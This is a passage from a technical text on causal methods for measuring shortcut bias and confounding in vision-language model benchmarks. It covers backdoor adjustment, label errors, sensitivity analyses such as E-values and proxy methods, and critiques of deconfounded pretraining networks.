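Darur and colleagues conclude that the original gap of 37 points probably overstates CLIP's bias. Their results show that a measured gender gap depends heavily on how the tester presents the task, but they are less convincing evidence that the gaps measured with help are closer to the truth. The gaps under the two kinds of help differ by 13 points for CLIP and have opposite signs for the 2B version of OpenCLIP. Adding the position to the caption also lowered average accuracy for BLIP2, from 61% to 56%, and for PaliGemma, from 44% to 36%, so it did not reliably make the task easier. The researchers warn that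 they have no strong evidence that the help improves spatial reasoning.

Some arithmetic clarifies how ability and bias mix here. Half of the photos have a male worker and half a female one, and there are only two captions to choose from. Let h be the share of all 230 photos for which the model picks "her". Accuracy for men is 1 minus the share of "her" on men's photos, and accuracy for women is the share of "her" on women's photos. The gap is therefore:

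accuracy for men − accuracy for women = 1 − 2h

The gap measures a model's overall preference for one pronoun. CLIP's gap of −37 points means that it picked "her" for 68.5% of the photos. This fell to about 60% when the caption included the position. A model that could always find the worker would pick "her" exactly half the time and have no gap, while a model that could not would have to rely on its preference. Without the position in the caption, CLIP averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

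Weak spatial reasoning is a property of the model and is the same for every photo, so it cannot confound the comparison by making gender and correctness vary together across photos. It does change how large the effect of gender is. A confounder would have to differ between photos, as distance from the camera would if the female workers stood closer. The benchmark balances one such variable, occupation, with five photos with a male worker and five with a female worker for each of its 23 occupations. The comparison does not adjust for the worker's distance or the photo's clarity. With 115 photos for each gender, CLIP's original gap has a standard error of about 6 points.

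Another way to separate ability from bias is to test ability first. VLind-Bench, as Fang and colleagues describe it, checks a model's commonsense knowledge and perception before it measures dependence on language. This avoids counting failures of perception as bias. But if each model is scored only on the items where it passed the checks, different models are scored on different items.

### Training-data statistics and factual answers

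Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used the backdoor formula itself in an earlier study of text-only models, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They asked whether language models rely on simple word counts in their training text to answer factual prompts, and tested 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families. Because the method requires counts from the training data, they had to train their own version of RoBERTa on text they could search.

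Their strongest result for BERT concerns words that often occur together. One example is the prompt "Safari is a product of ...". In the training text, Safari's most frequent partner is Apple, which occurs in the same sentence 269 times, compared with 256 times for Google. The treatment is whether a candidate answer is the most frequent partner, and the outcome is whether the model gives that answer, correct or not. The researchers also included prompts where the frequent partner is probably wrong, such as "Safari was sold to ...". They matched each most frequent partner with the next most frequent one for the same prompt, and adjusted for the number of co-occurrences, grouped into five bins.

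The adjusted effect was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large. Across 25 further copies of BERT-base, trained with different random starting points, it averaged 17.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6. It was between 14.0 and 16.5 points for the four ALBERT models and only 5.8 for RoBERTa. The effect also varied widely by kind of fact. In the 25 copies, it was 57.6 points for capitals and 1.9 for places of birth.

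Being the word that most often follows a given phrase had an effect of 12.4 points in BERT-base, after adjustment for whether the exact sentence occurred in training. Having the exact sentence in training had an effect of 3.0 points, after adjustment for the phrase, the fact and the number of times the two words occur together.

Elazar and colleagues checked the calculation with models whose behaviour they knew in advance. The effect of the most frequent partner was 100 points for a model that always chose it and 0.2 for a model that always gave the true answer. Untrained models with random parameters had effects between −0.1 and 0.5. These checks make it unlikely that the calculation produces large effects where none exist, but they can't show that the causal graph is right.

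The bins are a weak point because the top one covers every count over 1,000. Paris occurs with France 31,535 times and with Germany 3,042 times, so both counts fall in that bin, and the estimate mixes the effect of being the most frequent partner with the effect of being ten times as frequent. Elazar and colleagues state that they assume no hidden confounders, that this assumption cannot be tested with their data, and that they leave sensitivity analysis to future work. Their main results table gives only adjusted effects, so it does not show how much the adjustment changed the estimates.

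These are effects of the training data, not of a feature of the test input. The hypothetical intervention is changing the word counts and retraining the model. For photographs, the equivalent question is how well CLIP would recognise polar bears if fewer of its training photos had shown them on snow.

### Hip fractures on matched test sets

The clearest published contrast between unadjusted and adjusted performance comes from medical imaging. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained an image model on 17,587 hip radiographs and tested it on another 5,970, of which 207 showed a fracture. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random radiograph with a fracture higher than a random one without. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

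There was good reason to suspect shortcuts, because models could identify from the radiograph alone which scanner had taken it (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Hospital variables such as these predicted fracture better (0.89) than the image did (0.78), and adding the image to them did not improve the prediction.

Badgeley and colleagues then kept all 207 fractures and chose about 200 radiographs without fractures to compare with them. They chose these comparison radiographs at random for one test set and matched them increasingly closely to the fractures for the others:

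| Comparison radiographs | Size of test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched for all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The patient variables were age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The 95% interval for the last AUC is 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have had no ability to detect fractures beyond what these variables explain. Matching for age and sex alone would have revealed almost none of the problem, though many researchers would consider it a reasonable precaution.

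The design cannot show how much each variable contributed to the fall in AUC, because scanner, department and order priority tend to be correlated. The matched test sets also represent a different population. Doctors are more likely to mark an order as a priority if the patient seems badly hurt, so the matched comparison patients may have had other injuries or diseases that make their radiographs harder to distinguish from those showing fractures. Some of the fall could therefore come from a harder task. A harder task seems unlikely to explain a drop all the way to chance, and the study is probably right to conclude that the model's predictions came mainly from the patient and hospital variables.

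Matching does not always lower performance. In the same paper, Badgeley and colleagues applied the procedure to data from another hip-fracture model, by William Gale and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random sample and the fully matched one. This test was easier because fewer variables were available for matching, but the model's predictions clearly did not depend mainly on the variables that were matched.

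Later studies have reported strong hip-fracture models, but none seems to have repeated the test on sets matched for both patient and hospital variables. *Machine learning outperforms clinical experts in classification of hip fractures* (Murphy, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2022) reports a model that did better than specialists. A model can beat specialists and still rely on a shortcut, because a test set drawn from the same hospitals as the training set can contain the same clues about scanners and departments.

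Matching is harder when the tester has only images and no list of recorded variables. *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (2021) describes a method for comparing photos of people perceived as men and as women. The method calculates a propensity score for perceived gender from the internal features of an image-generating network, then discards photos without a suitable match. The score distinguished the two groups with 98.1% accuracy, or 97.2% on photos held out from fitting. The paper treats this accuracy as a requirement for matching, but such high accuracy is also a sign of poor overlap between the groups, and the few photos with a close match may be unusual.

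## When a confounder is missing or only partly measured

Adjusting for size reduced the gap in the animal example from 28 points to 10. The 10-point figure is right only if size blocks every backdoor path and the size labels are correct. In real test sets, at least one of these conditions often fails.

### Why the data cannot rule out a missing confounder

Suppose habitat has no effect, and an unrecorded feature of the photos, their clarity, explains the remaining 10 points. In this scenario, the model names the animal correctly in every clear photo and wrongly in every unclear one. Among the large animals, 90% of the aligned photos and 80% of the conflicting ones are clear. Among the small animals, the shares are 60% and 50%.

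These exactly match the four accuracies in the original table. The tester's account, in which clarity has no effect and habitat adds 10 points, produces the same table, so no calculation on the table can tell the two accounts apart. More photos from the same sources would only make the four estimates more precise. The sceptic can construct a matching account for any dataset by proposing a hidden variable that always equals S and so has the same association with B.

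Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, discuss two common checks. A balance test compares the groups on measured variables, so it can show that large animals are equally common in both groups after weighting, but not that blur is if nobody recorded it. A placebo test checks for an effect where there should be none. Either test can reveal a problem, but passing both does not prove that every confounder was measured. For that, the tester needs to know how people took and selected the photos, or to run a direct experiment.

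### The bias from omitting one confounder

The size of the bias is easy to calculate for one omitted confounder with two values. Code B as 1 for aligned photos and L as 1 for large animals, as before, and suppose that habitat and size do not interact:

P(S=1 | B, L) = α + τB + γL

Here τ is the true gap and γ is the difference in accuracy between large and small animals in the same habitat. A tester without size labels sees only the average over L within each value of B:

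P(S=1 | B) = α + τB + γP(L=1 | B)

Subtracting the conflicting average from the aligned one gives:

observed gap = τ + γ[P(L=1 | B=1) − P(L=1 | B=0)]

The second term is the bias. In the example, γ is 0.30 and the shares of large animals differ by 0.60, so the bias is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, the 18 points already attributed to the mix of sizes.

Cinelli and Hazlett write the regression version of this result, which economists call omitted-variable bias, as the product of two coefficients, γ and δ. They note that γ need not be a causal effect. For instance, a photo's source has no direct effect on the model's answer, but omitting it biases the gap if photos from one source are easier.

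A tester can also use the formula to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to account for the remaining 10 points. For example, blur would account for them if it lowered accuracy by 25 points and were 40 points more common among the conflicting photos, since 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Someone who has looked through the photos can judge whether those figures are plausible.

### Errors in the size labels

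Now suppose the tester has size labels, but 20% of them are wrong. The errors are random, so they do not depend on the size, the habitat or the model's answer. On average, the labelled table looks like this:

| Labelled size | Usual habitat | Unusual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 340 photos, 88.2% correct | 160 photos, 65.0% correct |
| Small | 160 photos, 75.0% correct | 340 photos, 51.8% correct |

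Each label covers half of the photos, so standardisation gives 81.6% for the usual habitat and 58.4% for unusual settings, an adjusted gap of 23.2 points. Adjustment has removed less than 5 of the 18 points of bias, even though four in five labels are correct.

The labels work so poorly because the same error rate produces very different mixtures in the cells. Of the 340 aligned photos labelled large, 320 (94%) show large animals. Of the 160 conflicting photos labelled large, only 80 do, because the conflicting photos include many more small animals that could be mislabelled. Comparing photos with the same label still compares groups whose true shares of large animals differ by 44 points, which leaves 0.30 × 0.44 = 13.2 points of bias. Smaller error rates also bias the estimate noticeably, with an adjusted gap of 18.4 points if 10% of the labels are wrong and 14.8 points if 5% are.

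The label is a proxy for size, so holding it constant leaves the backdoor path through the true size open. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, notes that a larger sample does not help.

The adjusted gap at least lies between the observed gap and the true one. According to *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016), adjustment generally brings this kind of improvement when the proxy has two values and its errors are unrelated to treatment and outcome, but confounders with more than two values need further conditions. *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2020) proves that the adjusted estimate lies between the observed and true values under a monotonicity condition that the tester can check. In this example, the condition is that accuracy in both habitats is higher for photos labelled large,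 which it is. The guarantee does not cover errors that depend on the model's answer, which can arise when the labeller and the tested model share mistakes.

### Recovering the true counts

A tester who knows the error rate can work back to the true table by applying the earlier correction for mislabelled shares to the counts in each habitat. If e is the share of wrong labels for both large and small animals:

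true large = [(1 − e) × labelled large − e × labelled small] / (1 − 2e)

For the aligned photos, this gives (0.8 × 340 − 0.2 × 160) / 0.6 = 400 large animals. The labelled cells contain 300 and 120 correct answers, so the model named (0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 120) / 0.6 = 360 large animals correctly. The accuracy is 90%, as in the original table. The same calculation recovers the other three cells and the 10-point gap.

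Pearl gives the formula for unequal error rates and credits the main idea to the epidemiologists Greenland and Lash. He calls the result effect restoration. With more than two categories, the tester arranges the error rates in a matrix and inverts it. If the errors depend on B or on correctness, each combination of B and S needs its own error rates. The double-labelled sample can supply these if it contains enough photos of every combination.

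The correction has a price in precision. Even if the tester knows the 20% error rate exactly, the standard error of the gap rises from 3.5 points to about 5.6, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 21. A slightly wrong error rate also does a lot of harm:

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Corrected gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19.9 points |
| 15% | 16.5 points |
| 20% (true) | 10.0 points |
| 25% | −6.4 points |

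An assumed error rate of 30% gives −15 correctly named small animals in the usual habitat, which is impossible. Pearl notes that such results show a conflict between the data and the assumed errors. But an error rate of 25% gives no impossible counts and reverses the sign of the gap.

Relabelling 500 randomly chosen photos would estimate the 20% error rate with a standard error of about 1.8 points. Using a rate 3.5 points too low or too high gives a corrected gap of about 15 points or 1 point, respectively, even before counting ordinary sampling error. Improving the labels therefore helps more than improving the correction. If good labels are too expensive, the tester should at least repeat the correction over the plausible range of error rates and report all the results.

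Oktay, Atrey and Jensen (2019) apply effect restoration with models learned from a second dataset. Pearl gives a reason to think some error rates transfer between datasets better than others. The share of large animals that a labeller calls large depends mainly on the labeller. The share of photos labelled large that really show large animals also depends on how common large animals are. In the example, this share is 94% in one habitat and 50% in the other. Even the more stable rates can change between datasets, as Mohammad and Younis found with DASH-B, so a second dataset is a fallback.

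In *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, Kuroki and Pearl (2014) derive conditions under which proxies for a confounder can recover the causal effect, with or without outside information.

### Adjusting for some of the confounders

Testers usually know only some of the confounders. Adjusting for those can move the estimate further from the truth, because the biases from known and unknown confounders can have opposite signs. They then partly cancel each other until the adjustment removes one of them.

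In another example, a different set of animal photos has a true gap of 10 points, and size again adds 18 points of bias. But wildlife photographers often work at dusk, so half of the aligned photos are dark, compared with 10% of the conflicting ones. Darkness lowers accuracy by 30 points and is unrelated to size within each habitat. It contributes −0.30 × 0.40 = −12 points, so the observed gap is 10 + 18 − 12 = 16. A tester who adjusts only for size gets 10 − 12 = −2, which is further from the true gap than the observed 16 and has the wrong sign.

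Adjustment can also amplify the bias from a hidden confounder. In a linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett's δ is the covariance of the confounder with B divided by the variance of B, after removing what the adjusted variables explain. Suppose the tester adjusts for an instruction that told photographers where to work. The instruction affects the habitat but has no other connection with the confounder or the model's answers. Adjusting for it leaves the covariance unchanged but reduces the remaining variance of B. If it halves that variance, δ and the bias both double. Pearl's *Linear Models* includes this bias amplification among the effects that simple path diagrams can explain.

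Adjustment is still worthwhile when a confounder is missing or only partly measured. A tester who expects all the biases to have the same sign can reasonably treat a partial adjustment as an improvement. When the signs are unknown, the tester should report the observed gap alongside each partial adjustment and list the suspected confounders with the direction each would push the result.

### Bounds without assumptions about confounding

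The tester can also calculate a range for the interventional accuracy without assuming anything about the hidden confounders. Half of the photos are aligned, and the model gets 84% of them right. If the animals in the other half were in their usual habitats, the model's accuracy on those photos could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The interventional accuracy for the usual habitat is therefore between 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 0% = 42% and 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 100% = 92%. For unusual settings, the same method gives a range of 28% to 78%.

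The smallest possible gap is 42 − 78 = −36 points and the largest is 92 − 28 = 64. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. *Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks* lists them as a remedy when a single estimate would rest on assumptions that can't be checked. With a two-valued B and a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so these bounds can never show that a shortcut matters.

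Two mild assumptions narrow the range considerably, to between 0 and 28 points. If moving the animal to its usual habitat never makes a photo harder, the gap cannot be negative. If the conflicting photos would on average be no easier than the aligned ones given the same habitat, the gap cannot exceed the observed 28 points. The second assumption is credible when most of the conflicting photos come from passers-by with phones, but not when they come from zoos. The first is more doubtful, because a fox may be easier to see on tarmac than in undergrowth.

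### E-values

Sensitivity analysis starts from the adjusted estimate and calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The E-value, introduced by the epidemiologists VanderWeele and Ding, expresses that strength as a ratio. The formula for a ratio R above 1 is:

E = R + √[R(R − 1)]

For a difference between two probabilities, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends dividing one adjusted probability by the other and using the ratio as R. The adjusted accuracies of 75% and 65% have a ratio of 1.154, which gives an E-value of about 1.58.

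A hidden feature could be just strong enough to explain the whole gap if it were 1.58 times as common among aligned photos as among conflicting ones of the same size and multiplied the model's accuracy by 1.58. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger to explain the gap.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to also calculate the E-value for the confidence interval, name specific confounders that might be missing, and compare the result with the associations of measured variables. The 95% interval for the accuracy ratio starts at about 1.05, which has an E-value of only 1.27. For comparison, large animals are four times as common among the aligned photos, and accuracy is 1.5 or 1.6 times as high for them, depending on the habitat. A second confounder as strong as size could easily explain the 10-point gap.

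The E-value depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. The adjusted error rates are 25% and 35%, a ratio of 1.4, which gives an E-value of 2.15. Counting successes gives 1.58 for the same gap. The higher figure is not more reassuring, because it refers to how much a confounder multiplies the error rate, and confounders can multiply a low error rate by a large factor. For example, small animals in their usual habitat have four times the error rate of large ones. Testers should state which version they use and compare it with the effect of size on the same scale.

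### Cinelli and Hazlett's method

Cinelli and Hazlett measure a confounder's strength as a share of variance explained. They use two such shares, both calculated after accounting for the measured variables. R²_B is the share of the remaining variance in B that the hidden confounder explains. R²_S is the share of the remaining variance in correctness that it explains, once B is also in the regression. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a tutorial for their software package, give the size of the bias as:

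|bias| = √[R²_S × R²_B / (1 − R²_B)] × standard error × √(degrees of freedom)

For the animal photos, the tester fits an ordinary linear regression of S on habitat and size. The coefficient for habitat is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.033 and 997 degrees of freedom. The package calculates a robustness value of 9.1% from these numbers. A confounder that explained 9.1% of the remaining variance in both habitat and correctness could reduce the gap to zero. One that explained 3.3% of each could make the gap statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

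The researchers also recommend reporting the extreme case in which a confounder explains all the remaining variance in correctness. Such a confounder would need to explain only 0.9% of the remaining variance in habitat.

A robustness value is hard to interpret without a benchmark. In this example, size explains 36% of the variance in habitat and 7.6% of the variance in correctness that habitat leaves unexplained. Putting these two figures into the bias formula gives a bias of about 22 points. A confounder with about half of each share (19% and 4%) would be enough to remove the 10-point gap. Cinelli and colleagues warn that using a measured variable's own figures can understate the bias from an equally strong hidden variable, and their package calculates a formal bound instead. Here the simpler calculation is enough to show that the 10-point estimate is fragile.

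Their own example uses a survey of refugees from Darfur to estimate how being injured in an attack changed people's attitudes towards peace. The attackers had little information about individuals but did target women, so the researchers can argue that, within a village, no hidden characteristic is likely to have affected who was harmed as strongly as gender did. For the animal photos, a tester would need a similar argument that nothing unmeasured differs between the habitats nearly as much as size does. The regression can't support that argument, though knowledge of how the photos were collected might.

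The method has clear advantages over the E-value. It also covers several hidden confounders acting together, even non-linearly, because a single confounder with the same explanatory power changes the estimate at least as much. Still, researchers seldom use any formal sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a strategy for causal inference without a randomised experiment, and only four of them included such an analysis.

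### Negative controls

A negative control is a variable that should be unrelated to B unless confounding is present. When a VLM benchmark asks several questions about one image, the model's answer to one question can serve as a negative control for another. Suppose B records whether word overlap favours the right answer to the first question. If the tester asks the questions separately, the first question's options cannot affect the model's answer to the second, but blur or clutter in the image can affect both answers.

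After adjusting for the measured confounders, the tester compares accuracy on the second question between images whose first question is aligned and those whose first question is conflicting. A difference suggests that some images are easier for reasons the adjustment missed. The comparison should hold the second question's B constant, because the same annotator may have written both questions, and the overlap in the second may therefore resemble the overlap in the first.

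A variable that might predict B but cannot affect S can serve the same purpose. For example, a photo's licence doesn't change what the model sees. If the licence still predicts correctness among photos with the same habitat and size, the photo's source probably affects the answers through something other than habitat and size, such as blur.

A negative control detects only the confounding it shares with the comparison of interest. If the question of interest is hard because of its wording, the control question won't reveal that. A null result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one. The tester also can't estimate the size of the bias from the control without assuming that the confounder affects both outcomes equally.

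### Proximal inference

Proximal inference uses two proxies for a hidden confounder to remove the bias it causes, without needing to know the proxies' error rates. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* is a basis for the method. In the animal example, suppose nobody knows the true sizes, but two people have labelled every photo by size. Each makes random errors 20% of the time, but the tester doesn't know that rate.

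Among the aligned photos that the second person labelled large, the first person also chose "large" 76.5% of the time, and the model was right 88.2% of the time. Among those that the second person labelled small, the figures are 50% and 75%. The tester now looks for two numbers, h(large) and h(small), that turn the first person's labels into the model's accuracy in both groups:

0.765 h(large) + 0.235 h(small) = 0.882

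0.5 h(large) + 0.5 h(small) = 0.75

The solution is h(large) = 1 and h(small) = 0.5. The first person labelled half of all the photos large, so the interventional accuracy for the usual habitat is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. For the conflicting photos, the same steps give h values of 0.9 and 0.4 and an interventional accuracy of 65%. The difference is 10 points, which matches the true gap. The h values are not accuracies, and in other examples they can be negative or above 1.

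The method works here because the mix of large and small animals varies with the second person's labels. The first person's labels and the model's accuracy both change with that mix, so we can see how a change in one corresponds to a change in the other. The two proxies do not both have to be labels. One proxy may also affect B, and the other may also affect correctness.

The conditions are still demanding. The two people's errors must be independent given the true size. If both tend to misjudge animals in tall grass, their agreement overstates their accuracy. Two VLMs would probably be a poor choice because models often make the same mistakes. Each proxy also needs at least as many values as the hidden confounder, so two-valued labels could not serve as proxies for five sources. The proxies must also capture every remaining confounder, which the data cannot confirm. Machine learning can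 infer substitutes for a hidden confounder from many measured variables, but those substitutes require their own assumptions.

### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment measures the effect of B through a mediator M, so it does not require the confounders of B and S to be known. It has three conditions:

1. B affects S only through M.
2. No backdoor path from B to M is open.
3. B blocks every backdoor path from M to S.

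The formula is then:

P(S=1 | do(B=b)) = Σ_m P(M=m | B=b) Σ_b′ P(S=1 | M=m, B=b′) P(B=b′)

The first factor is the effect of B on M. The inner sum is the effect of M on S, adjusted for B.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, use the model's chain of thought as the mediator. They prompt a language model for several chains of thought about a sentence, group similar ones, and pick the answer with the largest estimated effect. They acknowledge that the standard criterion does not apply directly to a fixed query and introduce a variant of the formula. They aim to choose better answers about text, so they do not estimate how much a shortcut contributes to a frozen model's accuracy.

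A VLM's chain of thought would fail all three conditions in the animal example. The background can affect the answer through internal processing that never appears in the written reasoning. The photo's source affects both the habitat and the animal's size, and size affects what the model writes, so there is a backdoor path from B to M. Even among photos with the same habitat, size can affect both the reasoning and the final answer.

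Using the model's internal activations as M, instead of its words, solves only the first problem. All the information about the image passes through some layer of the network, so that layer's full activations could carry the whole effect. But they also carry the size, blur and lighting, so the other two conditions are still unmet. Each photo's activations would also be practically unique, so the inner sum would have no aligned and conflicting photos with the same M to compare. It is hard to think of a natural VLM benchmark where front-door adjustment would work.

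### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable changes B in a way that is unrelated to the hidden confounders. Pearl, in *Mediating Instrumental Variables*, explains the need for one with the equation Y = bX + U, where ordinary regression gives the wrong value of b whenever the unobserved disturbances U are correlated with X. A valid instrument must affect X, be independent of the confounders, and have no effect on Y except through X.

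For the animal photos, a benchmark builder could instruct a random half of the photographers to look for animals in their usual habitats and leave the others free to choose. Some would ignore the instruction. Suppose 80% of the photos in the instructed group are aligned and the model gets 73% right, compared with 50% and 70% in the other group. The instruction raised accuracy by 3 points by changing the habitat in 30% of the photos, so the estimated effect of alignment is 3/0.30 = 10 points.

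With 500 photos in each group, the standard error of this estimate is about 9.5 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take roughly 10,000 photos in total. If instructed photographers also stood slightly closer to the animals and this raised accuracy by only 1 point, the estimate would rise by 3.3 points. When the effect of habitat varies between photos, the estimate describes only the photos whose habitat the instruction changed, and only if the instruction never pushed anyone towards the opposite choice.

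Existing benchmarks seldom contain a good instrument. The website a photo came from predicts its habitat, but it also predicts the photo's quality, which can affect correctness too. Drawing the wrong answers at random in a VCR-style question would change the word overlap, but it would also change how plausible those answers are, which affects correctness directly. If benchmark builders can randomise something, it is usually better to randomise the shortcut itself, as UrbanCars does with backgrounds, because the comparison then needs no instrument.

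### The activation-replacement study of gender bias

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, include a sensitivity analysis in their study of where in a VLM gender cues affect its answers. They tested eight open models on photos of people from the FACET and MS COCO datasets. They asked about each photo twice, first using the person's annotated gender (for example, whether the photo contained a male nurse) and then the opposite gender. They then repeated the second run with one layer's activations replaced by a mixture, 40% from the first run and 60% from the second, and measured how much the answer changed.

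For LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET, reversing the gender had a total effect of −0.1155 on the outcome, which measures how strongly the model favours "yes". The researchers attribute −0.0755 of this, or 65%, to the last language layer. They also tested six layers by weakening their weights, and weakening the layer with the second-largest attributed effect hardly changed the model's bias score. The correlation between the attributed effects and the changes in bias score was only 0.33, and the researchers caution against using their method to choose which layers to modify.

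The total effect is also a doubtful measure of bias. If a photo shows one male nurse, the right answer is "yes" to a question about a male nurse and "no" to one about a female nurse. A perfectly accurate model would therefore have the largest possible negative effect.

For the sensitivity analysis, Zhao and colleagues define a confounding strength γ and a correlation ρ, and adjust the effects as follows:

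adjusted total effect = total effect − γρ

adjusted natural indirect effect = natural indirect effect − 0.5γρ

The natural indirect effect is the part of the effect that passes through a layer when its activations are not replaced. The first equation resembles the omitted-variable formula, but a correlation generally doesn't equal a difference in prevalence. The difference in prevalence is ρ multiplied by the confounder's standard deviation and divided by the treatment's. In the animal example, the correlation and the difference in prevalence are both 0.6 because habitat and size each divide the photos in half.

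Zhao and colleagues give no justification for the strength parameters. They state no range for γ or ρ, do not compare either parameter with any measured variable, and do not derive the factor of 0.5. They define a robustness score as the share of confounding scenarios in which the conclusions hold, but report no value for it.

Such a score would mean little without a justification for the scenarios, because the same evidence can give different scores depending on the ranges chosen. For the total effect of −0.1155, if γ runs from 0 to 0.3 and ρ from −0.3 to 0.3, no combination changes the sign, so the score is 100%. If γ runs from 0 to 1 and ρ from −1 to 1, with all values equally likely, the score is about 68%.

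The units are also unclear. The paper describes its main effects as differences in logits, the raw scores behind the model's probabilities. But a separate comparison for the same model lists −0.115 for probabilities and −0.89 for logit differences, which suggests the main figure is a difference in probability. A given γ would represent a large confounder on one scale and a small one on the other.

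The total effect needs no correction for confounding. The researchers chose the gender in each prompt and ran both versions on every photo, so nothing about the photo can be correlated with the prompt, and ρ is zero. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their weighting analysis. Confounding could still affect the natural indirect effect, since features of a photo may influence both a layer's activations and the answer. But the paper doesn't explain how γ and ρ describe that relationship, and its estimates of the natural indirect effect are already close to zero, so subtracting 0.5γρ would produce an effect that comes only from the assumed confounding.

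## When a model infers the confounders

Proxies and instruments still require someone to record something about the photos. Many vision-language studies avoid this labelling by having the network infer the confounders during training, then applying the backdoor formula to them. They usually aim to estimate P(answer | do(input)), where the input is a question, an image, part of an image or the network's internal representation of one of these.

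For a frozen model, this quantity is not confounded. Apart from any random sampling, the model's answer depends only on the image and the question, so P(answer | do(input)) equals P(answer | input). Confounding can still distort an accuracy gap on test data, as size does in the animal example, but methods that infer confounders address how confounding affects what a model learns from training data.

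### Building a confounder dictionary

*Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents an influential version of this approach. Its network, VC R-CNN, learns to describe regions of an image by predicting what else is in the picture. Given a region that shows a toilet, for example, it may have to predict a person elsewhere in the photo. Ordinary training learns P(Y | X), where X is the toilet and Y is the person. Sinks are common near toilets, so photos with sinks dominate what the network learns. VC R-CNN is meant to follow the backdoor formula, which weights each other object z, such as a sink, by P(z) instead of P(z | X). When the researchers applied the formula to the object labels in MS-COCO, the probability of a person given a toilet went up, and the probability of a sink given a hair dryer went down.

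The network has to construct its own values of z:

1. An object detector turns each labelled region of the training images into a vector of features. Averaging the vectors for each object class gives one vector for "sink", one for "chair" and so on, 80 in all for MS-COCO. These averages are the confounder dictionary.
2. For each pair of regions, the network compares the features of Y's region with every dictionary entry. It gives each entry c an attention weight a_c, and the weights add up to 1.
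3. It multiplies each weight by P(z_c), the frequency of the class in the dataset, and adds up the entries: Σ_c a_c P(z_c) z_c.
4. It combines this sum with X's features to get a score for every class that Y could be. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
5. Training adjusts the network to make the correct class more probable. Other models can then use its region features for captioning or question answering.

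The backdoor formula averages the probabilities predicted for each value of z. VC R-CNN saves computation by averaging the scores first and applying softmax once:

E_z[softmax(f(x, z))] ≈ softmax(E_z[f(x, z)])

This approximation, the normalised weighted geometric mean, can be very inaccurate. Suppose there are two possible answers and two equally common values of z. If the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the first answer under one value and 1 to 1 under the other, its probabilities are 98.8% and 50%, which average to 74%. The approximation averages the scores instead, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

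In *DeVLBert*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) extended the method to images and text together. They started from ViLBERT, a network that learns from captioned web images by filling in hidden words and objects, and added dictionaries of 1,600 object classes and 156 nouns. In their data, the probability of a visible shirt given the word "instrument" was 5.98%, and adjustment lowered it to 3.10%. They suggest that the shirt and the word have a common cause, a person. They state that their goal is to learn representations that work well on new data, not to perform causal inference in the theoretical sense.

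### Departures from the backdoor formula

In *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models*, Cornille, Laenen and Moens (2022) compared both methods with the formula. One of their examples is the effect of umbrellas on puddles, with rain clouds and sprinklers as confounders. The formula needs four terms, one for each combination of clouds and sprinklers being present or absent, but the dictionary methods have only two, one for each confounder.

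Cornille and colleagues show that the two calculations can still agree, apart from scaling, under two assumptions that the original papers don't state: the confounders are independent, and the averaged vector is different for every combination of them. The first assumption seems stronger than this step needs. Suppose rain clouds appear in 30% of images and sprinklers in 10%, with vectors r and s, and a vector of zeros represents an absent object. The average over the four combinations is (0.3r + 0.1s)/2, regardless of how often rain clouds and sprinklers appear together.

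A more serious problem is that DeVLBert's final version predicts the object from the weighted dictionary entries alone. X now affects the prediction only through the weights, so the calculation cannot give the effect of X with the confounders held constant.

The attention weights also conflict with the formula, which weights each z by P(z) whatever the input. Weights that depend on the input can reintroduce P(z | X). *Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in using such weights. Hu and colleagues modified LLaVA to stop it from reporting absent objects, such as chairs around a table that has none. They averaged the model's internal features for each object class over 5,000 sampled instances and added the resulting dictionaries at the projector, which passes image features to the language model, and at the language model's last layer. Attention alone determines the weights,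 with no term for how common each class is. The backdoor formula does not allow weights that adapt to the input, though Hu and colleagues present them as an advantage.

Training does not correct this. All three networks learn by predicting words or objects that occurred in the training data. For a sufficiently flexible network, the best prediction of such data is the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X), even when the network's output is labeled P(Y | do(X)).

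### What a dictionary entry represents

Even with the right weights, the formula would remove confounding only if the dictionary entries stood for suitable variables. Some might, as a rain cloud is a plausible common cause of umbrellas and puddles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many confounders are not objects, but argue that objects can stand in for them, as a toaster might for "kitchen". Adjusting for such a proxy generally leaves some of the bias.

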